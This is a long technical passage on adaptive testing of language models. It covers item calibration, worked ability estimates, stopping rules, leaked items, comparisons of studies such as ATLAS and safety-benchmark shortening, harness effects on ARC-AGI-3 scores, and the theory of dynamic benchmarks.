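Before an adaptive test can choose items, it needs to know their difficulties. Organisers estimate these from the answers of earlier models, a step called calibration. Balkır and colleagues use a shortcut. If the average ability is zero and a share p of the earlier models solved an item, its difficulty is

b = ln((1 − p)/p).

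An item that half of the earlier models solved has a difficulty of 0, one that 80% solved has a difficulty of −1.39, and one that 20% solved has a difficulty of 1.39. The shortcut is exact only if the earlier models are all equally able. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 1, an item that 20% of them solve has a difficulty of about 1.6 rather than 1.39, so the shortcut places hard items too close to the middle of the scale.

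More complete methods estimate abilities and difficulties together. A program can start with rough abilities based on each model's total score, find the difficulties that best fit the answers, use these to improve the abilities, and repeat until the estimates barely change. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of over 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 models, and built adaptive testing into HELM, Stanford's system for running benchmarks. They then used the formula to predict answers they had held back. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the formula had given the right answer a higher chance of being correct about 83% of the time.

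They also found that estimated ability ranked models exactly as the average score did. The one-parameter model always gives this result when every language model answers the same items, because estimated ability then depends only on the number of right answers. The method becomes useful when language models answer different items.

Some question banks use difficulty estimates from human exams. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested language models on 2,815 secret questions calibrated with the help of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. With that many students, the difficulty estimates are very precise, but they only range from −1.11 to 1.44. Even the hardest question would be 1.56 units too easy for a language model with an ability of 3, so no selection rule could find a question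 that matches its ability.

### Four rounds of an adaptive test

Once the bank is calibrated, the adaptive test runs as a loop:

1. Start with a prior, a statement of which abilities are plausible before the model has answered anything.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of ability.
3. Score the model's answer and update the estimate.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough. Otherwise, return to step 2.

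Zhuang and colleagues compare adaptive testing to binary search, in which each answer rules out part of the range. In an adaptive test, however, a model may fail an easy item or guess a hard one correctly, so no single answer completely rules out any ability level.

In this example, the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of models between −1 and 1. The bank has one item at every tenth of a unit, and all items follow the one-parameter formula. The updating rule is to choose the most probable ability, given the prior and all the answers so far. With this prior, it is the value of θ for which

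θ = (number of right answers) − (expected number of right answers at θ).

The expected number is the sum of the chances P for the items asked so far. A computer tries different values of θ until the two sides of the equation agree. The standard error is 1/√(1 + sum of P(1 − P)), where the 1 comes from the prior.

| Round | Difficulty of the item | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
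| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Right | 0.70 | 0.71 |

After round 3, the model has two right answers. At θ = 0.44, its chances of answering the three items correctly are 0.61, 0.51 and 0.44, which add up to 1.56. Subtracting this from 2 gives 0.44, which equals θ. In round 4, the item closest to θ in difficulty, at 0.4, has already been used, so the test uses the one at 0.5. The fifth item would have a difficulty of 0.8.

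The first answer moved the estimate by 0.40, but by the time the standard error reaches 0.3, an answer to a matched item moves it by only about 0.05. A standard error of 0.3 requires 11.1 units of information. The prior supplies 1, and the rest takes a little over 40 matched items. This bank has too few items to get there. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that an item's information, added up over the whole ability scale, equals its discrimination, which is 1 here. Ten items per unit of ability can therefore supply only about 10 units of information at any one ability, however long the test runs. The prior brings the total to 11, just short of 11.1. A bank with 100 items per unit of ability would have more than enough.

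Other updating rules differ mostly in the early rounds. Baker's rule uses no prior and sets the ability estimate so that the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. After one right answer and no wrong ones, no finite ability satisfies this. The nursing exam avoids the problem by crediting each student with one right and one wrong answer to imaginary items of average difficulty. A first right answer to a real item of average difficulty would give an estimate of 0.69, instead of 0.40 as in the example. Zheng and colleagues use the same normal prior as the example but take the probability-weighted average of the plausible abilities instead of the most probable one.

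The prior can substantially bias the estimate when a new model is much better than the earlier ones. If the model's true ability is 3, the prior in the example still pulls the estimate down by about 0.27 when the standard error reaches 0.3. Balkır and colleagues use a much wider prior (variance 25), which would reduce the pull to about 0.01.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to end the test once the ability estimate reaches a fixed precision. Zheng and colleagues stop at a standard error of 0.3 or less. But the sensible stopping point depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. To decide whether a model reaches a pass mark, the test can end once the estimate is two standard errors away from the mark, a rule Linacre describes for pass-or-fail exams. For example, if the pass mark is an ability of 1.0 and the estimate is 2.0, about 16 matched items are enough, because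 they reduce the standard error to 0.45. Someone still has to show that models above the pass mark are good enough for the job.

A test meant only to rank models needs to separate just those next to each other in the ranking. Balkır and colleagues stop when they are confident about the order of every adjacent pair, and report a tie if the budget runs out first. Suppose two models have ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, and the chance that the first model is better is about 92%. The rule requires 97.5%, which would take about 86 matched items per model instead of 45. Models far apart in ability need many fewer items, so the test can use more of its questions on close pairs.

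Checking whether to stop after every item makes the test more likely to end too soon by chance. Balkır and colleagues therefore require at least 10 items per model.

### From ability back to a score

Few people know what an ability of 0.70 means, so evaluators usually convert it into an expected score on the whole bank by averaging the model's chance of answering each item correctly. The test characteristic curve, as Baker calls it, links ability to the expected number of right answers.

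Suppose a bank has 300 items, with 100 each at difficulties of −2, 0 and 1. A model with an ability of 0.70 has a 93.7%, 66.8% and 42.6% chance of answering an item correctly in the three groups, respectively, so its expected score on the full bank is 67.7%. An adaptive test would mostly give this model items from the hardest group, and the model would get about 43% of them right. Reporting 43% as its score would seriously understate how well it would do on the full bank.

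A standard error of 0.3 in ability corresponds to about 5 points in the expected score here, whereas 45 randomly drawn items would have a standard error of 7 points. An adaptive test precise enough to place a model roughly on the scale may still be too short to separate two leading models.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, use the answers that the test has already collected and the formula only for the rest:

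expected score = (right answers so far + sum of P over the unasked items)/(number of items in the bank).

If the model gets 19 of 45 items from the hardest group right, the formula predicts about 184 right answers on the other 255. The estimated score is 203/300, or 67.7%. As the model answers more of the bank's 300 items, the estimate depends less on the formula, and it equals the actual score once the model has answered them all.

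### Does one number describe a model's ability?

Comparing models that answered different items is fair only if the formula fits all of them. The roadmap by Truong and colleagues describes such fairness as an aspiration, met when the assumptions are correct but not guaranteed by the theory.

This kind of adaptive test assumes that a single ability explains the answers. The assumption fails in Linacre's example of a mathematics problem written in difficult prose, where a wrong answer may mean weak arithmetic, weak reading or both. Adapting the questions can make the problem worse. If most of the hard items in a bank are about mathematics, a model that is good at mathematics and poor at law will soon get hardly any law questions, and its ability estimate will be too high for law.

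*JE-IRT* (2025) analysed the answers of 112 models on ten benchmarks and found that stronger models routinely miss items that weaker ones solve. It concludes that no single ranking holds even within one benchmark. But the one-parameter formula, which gives each model a single ability, also predicts such reversals. On an item with a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 1 fails 27% of the time and a model with an ability of 0 succeeds half the time, so only the weaker model solves the item in 13% of cases. Reversals are evidence against a single ability only if they are more common than the formula predicts.

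*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that a single ability may describe language models better than it describes people, because all of these models first learn to predict internet text. Truong and colleagues cite some support from a study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across benchmarks. The remaining third may be enough to change the order of models that are close overall.

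Evaluators can run a separate test for each subject, require a minimum number of items from each, or estimate several abilities at once. In the last case, each item has a separate discrimination value for each ability. When She and Lin tried this on an agent that answers questions about company data, their test estimated the agent's full score more accurately than the one-parameter test at every test length. But their test, unlike the one-parameter test, also let items differ in discrimination, so the extra abilities may not explain all of the improvement.

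### Items that share a source

Adding up the information from each item assumes that, for a model of given ability, the answers are independent of one another. Five questions about one passage can break this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Items from one template, or translations of one problem, can break it too. In the extreme case, 45 matched items form nine groups of five, and a model always gets the items in a group all right or all wrong. The test then provides only as much information as nine items. Its true standard error is 0.67, but the formula gives 0.3, so an adaptive test that relied on the formula would stop much too early.

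A common check, Yen's Q3, takes two items, subtracts each model's predicted chance of success from its actual result on each, and measures how the remainders correlate across models. If the remainders tend to rise and fall together, the items share something besides ability. *CalibratedRubric* names this as the right check for its own items but did not complete it. Zheng and colleagues ran it on their medical questions and found no pair with a correlation above 0.20, but they used the students' answers. Even if two questions are independent for students, a model's answers to both may depend on the same web page in its training data.

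### Few earlier models, and related ones

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibration from large human samples. If the abilities are known and close to an item's difficulty, the information formula gives a standard error for that difficulty of 0.49 with 17 models, 0.20 with 100 models and 0.01 with 40,000 students.

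Random errors in difficulty matter less than these figures suggest. Over 45 items, independent errors of 0.49 mostly cancel out and raise the standard error of the ability estimate only from 0.30 to 0.31. Errors in discrimination are more serious, because a test that selects informative items tends to pick those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, which makes the ability estimate seem more precise than it is.

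A lack of earlier models most affects the difficulty estimates for hard items, which are the ones needed to test a new leading model. If only 5 of 100 models solved an item, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.46, and if none did, there is no finite estimate.

Calibrating on related models can produce errors that all point the same way and so do not cancel out. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on 17 models at four temperature settings each (temperature controls how random a model's answers are), which gave 68 sets of answers but far fewer than 68 independent test-takers. If the calibration models share a weakness, items that expose it will look hard for all models. Zhuang and colleagues report that GPT-4o and almost all other models of the time answered that 9.12 is larger than 9.9. A bank calibrated on those models would rate this question as hard, and a model from a new family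 that lacked the weakness would get too much credit for answering it correctly. Conversely, if a group of items is half a unit harder for a new family than for the earlier models, the family's ability estimate from those items will be half a unit too low.

Difficulties from human exams have the same weakness in a stronger form, since people and language models find different things hard.

### Answers that change between runs

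Zhuang and colleagues asked ChatGPT one multiple-choice question five times and got four different options. The formula treats every answer as partly a matter of chance, but it assumes that the chance of a correct answer stays fixed. If organisers calibrate a question bank with one prompt, temperature or harness and test a new model with another, the ability estimate also reflects the change in conditions. An update to a hosted model has the same effect. Truong and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's ability on a safety test at −0.63 in January 2023, 0.99 in June and 0.02 in November.

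Repeating each item and averaging the scores reduces the noise from individual runs. Balkır and colleagues have adapted the theory to scores between 0 and 1, so a test could record three right answers out of five as 0.6. But if a model always gives the same answer to an item, repeating the item adds no information. Counting five attempts at one item as five separate items would make the reported standard error too small.

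Adaptive testing also makes two runs harder to compare. One different answer early on can lead to a different set of items, so the evaluator can no longer pair the answers item by item. She and Lin report that their company chose a fixed subset of questions for regular use, although an adaptive test had been more accurate, partly so that developers could compare the same questions from run to run.

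### Leaked items in an adaptive test

A leak can distort the difficulty estimates or the ability estimate, depending on when it happens. If the earlier models used for calibration had already seen an item, many of them solved it from memory, so its estimated difficulty is too low. A later model that has not seen the item is then penalized too heavily for getting it wrong. Zhuang and colleagues imitated such leaks by putting the answers to half of a benchmark's items, or hints to them, in the models' prompts. The estimated guessing parameter, c, was significantly higher for those items on all three benchmarks they tried.

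If a question leaks after calibration, its difficulty rating is still right, but a new model's answer to it is not a fair sign of ability. In the worked example, if the model had memorized the answer in round 3, its ability estimate would have been 1.03 instead of 0.44, and the test would have moved on to harder questions.

A leak can inflate the result of a longer adaptive test more than that of a full run. If the model with an ability of 0.70 has memorised 20% of the items in each group of the 300-item bank, its score on the whole bank rises by 0.20 × (1 − 0.677), or about 6.5 points. In an adaptive test, it gets 54% of the hardest group right instead of 43%, which raises its estimated ability to 1.16 and its expected score on the bank by 7.7 points. The adaptive result rises more because the adaptive test contains a larger share of items that the model would otherwise miss.

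In principle, odd patterns of answers can reveal that test items have leaked. Linacre's demonstration program marks an answer as surprising when a test-taker solves a very hard item or fails a very easy one, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest looking for models that solve hard items but fail simpler ones. But an adaptive test mostly uses items that the model has about an even chance of solving, so neither a right nor a wrong answer is surprising. To check for leaks, organisers can add a few items that are much too hard or too easy for the model's estimated ability. If they suspect that part of the item bank has become public, they can also recalibrate the bank using the answers collected since the test began.

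## How accurate are adaptive tests of language models?

Researchers check an adaptive test's accuracy by also giving the model every item in the bank and comparing the two results. They usually report the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between them. An adaptive test should be more accurate than a random sample of the same length, since a random sample needs no calibration. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the term "benchmark prediction" for the wider family of methods that estimate scores partly from existing results.

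### ATLAS on five benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested a system called ATLAS on several thousand models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each of five benchmarks, they calibrated the three-parameter formula on 90% of the models and tested ATLAS on the rest. For HellaSwag, they used 3,467 models for calibration and 386 for testing. They first removed items that nearly every model solved or that hardly separated strong models from weak ones, which left a bank of 5,600 items.

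ATLAS stops when the calculated standard error of ability reaches 0.1, after at least 30 items. On HellaSwag it needed 41 items on average, and its ability estimates missed the full-bank ones by an average of 0.157. With 100 random items the error was 0.240. The table shows all five benchmarks, with accuracy errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
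| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS estimated ability more accurately than random items did on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth. But most people want a percentage score, and the random items estimated that more accurately on three of the five.

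The random samples were longer than the ATLAS tests, so this comparison slightly favors them. The error of a random sample shrinks roughly with the square root of its length, so 41 random HellaSwag items would have an error of about 3.7 points. By the same rule, ATLAS would be more accurate than random samples of equal length on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, less accurate on GSM8K and slightly less accurate on ARC.

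Li and colleagues summarise their results with an efficiency score, the error multiplied by the number of items, where lower is better. This score favours short tests too much, because halving a random sample improves its score by 29% even though its error rises by about 41%.

The stopping rule also seems to understate the error. If the standard error were 0.1, the mean absolute error would be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K it was nearly twice that. This could be because answers to different items are correlated for reasons other than ability, or because the study used a different method to estimate ability from the full bank.

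### Models in training, graded answers and predicted difficulties

Short tests are especially useful during training, when developers test a model many times. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and then tested saved versions of six other models. If a model improves steadily, its scores should rise smoothly. With 100 items per benchmark, the total up-and-down movement in scores was about 6 times the overall gain for the adaptive test and about 30 times for a fixed subset of the same size.

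The study also used each score to predict a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same kind. With 10 items, the adaptive test was off by 10 places on average and a fixed subset by 20. With 143 items, the two were nearly equal (8.6 and 8.7 places). After further analysis, the study attributed the better predictions to item response theory and the smoother curves to adaptive selection. On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random samples on both measures with one-fiftieth as many items.

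Summaries and translations are usually graded on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of being marked right or wrong. Balkır and colleagues tested their version of the theory for such scores on five tasks with 21 models. In each round they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Using 2% of the items, the adaptive test averaged 0.75, while random sampling of the same number of items averaged 0.62. Four models form six pairs, so the adaptive test put an average of about 0.75 pairs per ranking in the wrong order, and random sampling about 1.1. When the method classified a pair's order as confident, that order was right 99% of the time.

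The Stanford evidence for adaptive selection is more limited. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues illustrate it with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one dataset, Civil Comments. Over the first 200 questions, the adaptive test estimated the model's ability with clearly less error than random selection did. The more original part of the Stanford work is a model that predicts a question's difficulty from its text, so organisers could add new questions without first collecting answers from many models.

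Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give some reason for caution about predicting an item's difficulty from its text. Their system learned each item's properties from the answers of 12 models and predicted held-out answers with 80.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 78.1% when they replaced each item's arbitrary label with a numerical summary of its text. They argue that questions with similar wording can behave quite differently as test items. But the drop is small, and the experiment did not involve entirely new questions, which would be the real test of a difficulty predictor.

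### Medical and safety tests

Zheng and colleagues first ran their medical test on simulated test-takers. Adaptive selection needed 58 questions on average to reach a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 89 for random selection. The simulated answers followed the formula exactly, so this result is close to a best case.

On 38 real models, the adaptive test used an average of 37 of the 2,815 questions and cut the running time from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full question bank. Their typical error was 0.150, compared with 0.174 for random questions.

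The study also reports that the adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, which is hard to believe. Neighbouring models differ by only 0.08 on average in full-bank ability, so errors of 0.15 should have swapped many of them. Some ability estimates also don't fit the models' answers. Qwen2.5-3B got 15 of its 24 adaptive questions right and received an ability of −0.24. That estimate could be correct only if its questions were about 0.65 units easier than the bank's average, which is more than three standard deviations. The published estimates may contain a mistake, and if so, the correlation and the error are unreliable too.

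For safety tests, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used six benchmarks on which 29 to 82 models had already been run. A model passes an item if it responds safely. The researchers set aside ten models at random, calibrated on the rest, and measured how well a short test ranked the ten compared with their full safety scores. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. The fixed subset in the table consists of the items that together most reduced the standard errors of the calibration models:

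| Benchmark | Items used | Items in benchmark | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, fixed subset | Rank correlation, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
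| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The study's headline saving of 99.9% comes from AIR-Bench, where six items were enough. A random sample of 38 items reached 0.93 on the same benchmark, so adaptive selection saved about 30 items compared with random sampling. The saving of 5,688 items is relative to running the full benchmark.

The adaptive test failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Estimating ability from random items also gave 0.97, so the problem is the choice of items, not the ability formula. A fixed subset required to cover all difficulty levels reached 0.91. The adaptive test probably concentrated on too narrow a group of items, and making the test longer did not fix this.

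### An agent that keeps changing

Unlike a leaderboard operator, a company that runs an agent in production tests nearly the same system again and again, and a full test is slow. For example, She and Lin studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run.

They collected 574 runs over 52 days, calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days, and tested each method on the 287 later ones. This is closer to real use than a random split, because the methods had to work on versions of the agent that came after the calibration. The errors below are in percentage points of the full pass rate:

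| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The one-ability test did worse than random sampling on tests of up to 75 questions. After 20 questions, the formula has to predict the other 499 answers, so a small flaw in the formula can shift the whole score. A longer test depends less on these predictions.

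The version with several abilities beat random sampling at every length. By interpolation, 100 of its questions were as accurate as about 180 random ones, and 200 were as accurate as about 330. It therefore needed roughly 40% fewer questions than random sampling, a useful reduction but much smaller than the 90% or more that other studies report against a full run. However, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* got worse results with several abilities than with one ability per benchmark.

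She and Lin chose their fixed subset by sorting the questions by difficulty, cutting the list into equal groups and taking the middle question of each. With 200 or more questions, more elaborate methods, which grouped questions by their past results or estimated properties, did worse than random sampling.

They also tried to save time by reusing old results. If a question had passed or failed almost every time in the previous week, they assumed the same result again. The resulting score estimates were poor, with an error of 1.54 points even though the agent still had to answer 69% of the questions. A slightly smaller random sample had an error of 0.93 points. But the method ranked the runs well, because counting a question that passes 90% of the time as a certain pass shifts the scores of similar runs by similar amounts and mostly preserves their order.

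The fixed subset also worked on other agents when She and Lin applied it, without recalibration, to 299 runs of five agent families with different tools and models. With 200 questions, its error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling, although random sampling was slightly better for one small family. A 200-question subset calibrated on 14 runs from a single day did as well as one calibrated on all 287. However, the original agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so these results don't show how well the methods would work after a sudden improvement.

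### New models that are better than all the old ones

Most of the other studies also avoid that problem. Li and colleagues chose test models with the same spread of ability as the calibration models, while Spagliardi and colleagues and Balkır and colleagues split their models at random between calibration and testing. The test models therefore mostly resembled the calibration models, whereas a developer's new leading model would not.

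The 2025 paper *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* argues that prediction methods fail when new models are much better than earlier ones. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and concluded more cautiously that the advantage of using past answers may shrink in this case, and that random sampling can remain competitive.

One cause is a shortage of hard items. Zhou and colleagues analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found that difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the best models have abilities well above 3.0. With a gap of two units, a test needs more than twice as many items as it would if they matched the model's ability, even if it selects them perfectly. The exact gap is uncertain because the study estimated the properties of so many items from only 12 models, but the benchmarks were clearly too easy for the best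 of them.

A new model may also have different strengths from earlier ones. Suppose a benchmark is half algebra and half geometry, and algebra questions separated the earlier models best. An informative subset might then be 80% algebra. If a new model solves 95% of the algebra and 70% of the geometry, its full score is 82.5%, but its plain average on the subset is 90%. Adding more questions in the same mix would not remove this error. A random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of 3.8 points here, but its score is correct on average, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows.

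Evaluators can combine the two approaches by predicting every answer from past data, running a random sample of items, and correcting the predicted score by the average error on that sample. Suppose the formula predicts 75% for the whole benchmark and 76% for the sampled items, but the model solves 84% of the sample. The prediction was 8 points too low on the sample, so the corrected score is 83%. The random sample prevents a systematic error like the one in the algebra example. The corrected score is also more precise than the sample average if the predictions are good, but the gain is small if past data is a poor guide to the new model's answers.

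### Calibration, waiting time and fixed subsets

Calibration can take more computation than it saves. Balkır and colleagues needed 68 full runs to calibrate each task. If every later test saves 98% of a run, it takes about 70 tests to make up for the calibration. That is reasonable for a company that tests daily but not for a researcher comparing five models. Calibration takes almost no extra computation when someone has already published many models' answers to every item, as with the Open LLM Leaderboard.

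An adaptive test can also take longer than the full benchmark. Suppose each task takes an agent five minutes and the evaluator can run 50 tasks at once. A 500-task benchmark finishes in 50 minutes, but an adaptive test that chooses 200 tasks one at a time takes almost 17 hours. Choosing 20 at a time would bring this down to 50 minutes, though the test would adapt only ten times. The delay matters less for short questions. ATLAS took between 9 and 76 seconds per model to choose its items.

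Another drawback is that models answer different questions. On HellaSwag, two models tested with ATLAS shared about 11% of their items, or four or five questions out of 41. This rules out paired comparison and makes it hard for a developer to see which tasks a new version has started to fail. One advantage is that a model's developer sees less of the question bank.

A fixed subset avoids the delay and keeps the questions the same. In the studies above, it usually came close to the adaptive test once it had about 100 items. She and Lin settled on fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions, partly because their company's system runs questions in parallel and users want to know the workload in advance. They recommend regular full runs to check the subset, and recalibration after major changes to the agent. Full runs would also help show whether developers have tuned the agent to the subset. Adaptive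 selection is more attractive when each answer is expensive, the test must be very short, or the models differ widely in ability.

### How much a cheap copy of a score is worth

Short tests can reproduce a full benchmark score to within a few points, at least for models that resemble earlier ones. The best adaptive methods need fewer questions than random sampling, but some adaptive methods did worse than random sampling, and Ling and colleagues found that no level of shortening is safe for every benchmark. Even a subset that preserves the overall ranking can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

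The error added by adaptive testing is often tolerable because the full score is uncertain too. If an agent passes 70% of 519 questions, its score has a standard error of 2.0 points as an estimate of how it would do on similar questions. The 200-question adaptive test missed the full score by 1.03 points on average, which raises the standard error to about 2.4 points if the two errors are independent. With 200 random questions and no past data, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

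All these studies treat the full benchmark's result as correct. An adaptive test that reproduced every SWE-bench Verified score exactly would reproduce the effects of the benchmark's leaked answers and 82 faulty items. Evaluators can remove faulty items while shortening a test, but then the old score is no longer the right target. Ling and colleagues call this repair rather than compression, and say the result needs validating as a new benchmark.

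## How can a test be made harder and still give comparable scores?

An adaptive test can only choose from the questions in its bank, so organisers eventually have to add harder ones. This restores the score gaps between leading models, but 60% on the new edition may reflect more ability than 80% on the old one. Organisers must therefore find questions whose difficulty comes from the ability being tested, and put scores from both editions on one scale.

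### How quickly tests saturate

Many benchmarks saturate within two years. By Akhtar and colleagues' index, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. With only 60 benchmarks in the study, this difference is not statistically significant.

Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. The same scores of 92% and 88% that gave an index of 0.82 on a test with 500 items would give 0.41 on one with 10,000. The study also found no benefit from keeping items private, but it could easily have missed one because only four of its benchmarks were private.

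Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Leading models have since caught up with ARC-AGI, one of the paper's examples of a test that remained unsaturated.

### Three editions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle in the first two editions gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third edition consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover the goal and the rules by playing.

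Scores on the first edition rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A preview of OpenAI's o3, trained on the test's public practice tasks, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By June 2026 the best score was 98.5%. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results table now share that score, so the test can no longer separate them.

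The second edition stayed difficult for about a year. ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best* listed Claude Opus 4 as the leader in mid-2025, with 8.6%. The best commercial model had reached 37.6% by ARC Prize's review at the end of that year. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on the third edition, released in March 2026. Scores since then depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize uses two harnesses and reports their scores separately. The standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own tools for managing long tasks, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material.

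| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test is saturated with the adapter but still separates the models well on the standard harness. The order also changes, as Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter.

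OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the adapter score is more relevant to someone choosing a product, who will probably use it with the developer's tools, while tracking progress requires the same harness throughout. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter raises the same model's score, by 16.5 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47.7 for Gemini 4 Argon.

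### Writing items that current models fail

Adding steps to a generated problem, as in the graph-based tests, makes it harder in a predictable way. For other kinds of test, someone has to find out what models get wrong. On the Dynabench platform, people write questions for a model and see at once whether it fails. The questions it gets wrong go into the collection, developers build better models, and people then look for the new models' mistakes. Adversarial filtering, which takes less work, starts with an existing collection and removes the items that a chosen model solves.

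Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models keep improving as such rounds continue. They assume that developers can always build a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current collection, and that people can find a fair sample of the cases it still gets wrong. Each round adds those failures to the collection, and every round has equal weight.

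Suppose ε is 1%, and the original collection represents all the cases that matter. The first model fails on 1% of cases. In the next round, these failures make up half of the collection, so a second model with a 1% error rate on that collection can miss at most 2% of them. The two models therefore fail together on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning for a third round shows that a majority vote among the three models is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

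Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error stays at the order of ε² however many rounds are added. Intuitively, each round's failures make up a smaller share of the growing collection. Once the collection has a hundred equal parts, a model with a 1% error rate could fail one part completely, including cases that earlier models had handled. A more elaborate design runs several of these sequences and feeds their combined model into another sequence. This reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes much more organising.

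These are worst-case results about models trained on the collected items. Developers of language models also train on much other material, so their progress need not stall after three rounds. The paper's result on label noise matters more for testing. When some answers in the key are wrong, a search for items the model fails increasingly collects the items with wrong answers.

When hard items are chosen because models fail them, better models make more checking necessary, because faulty items make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and a model is marked wrong on all 20. If it solves 95% of the other 980, it also fails 49 sound items, so 29% of its recorded failures are faulty items. A better model that solves 99% of the sound items fails only about 10 of them, so two-thirds of its recorded failures are faulty items. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench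 Verified, which found serious flaws in 59% of the items that o3 often failed, fits this pattern.

### Which models does the selection penalise?

Selecting items by one model's failures also makes the test unfair to that model and can give equally able models very different scores. Suppose models A, B and C would each solve 80% of a large pool, and the organisers keep only the items that A fails. If A always gives the same answers, it scores 0% on the new test. B is a later version of A and shares many of its weaknesses, so it scores 40%. C comes from another developer and its failures are unrelated to A's, so it still scores 80%.

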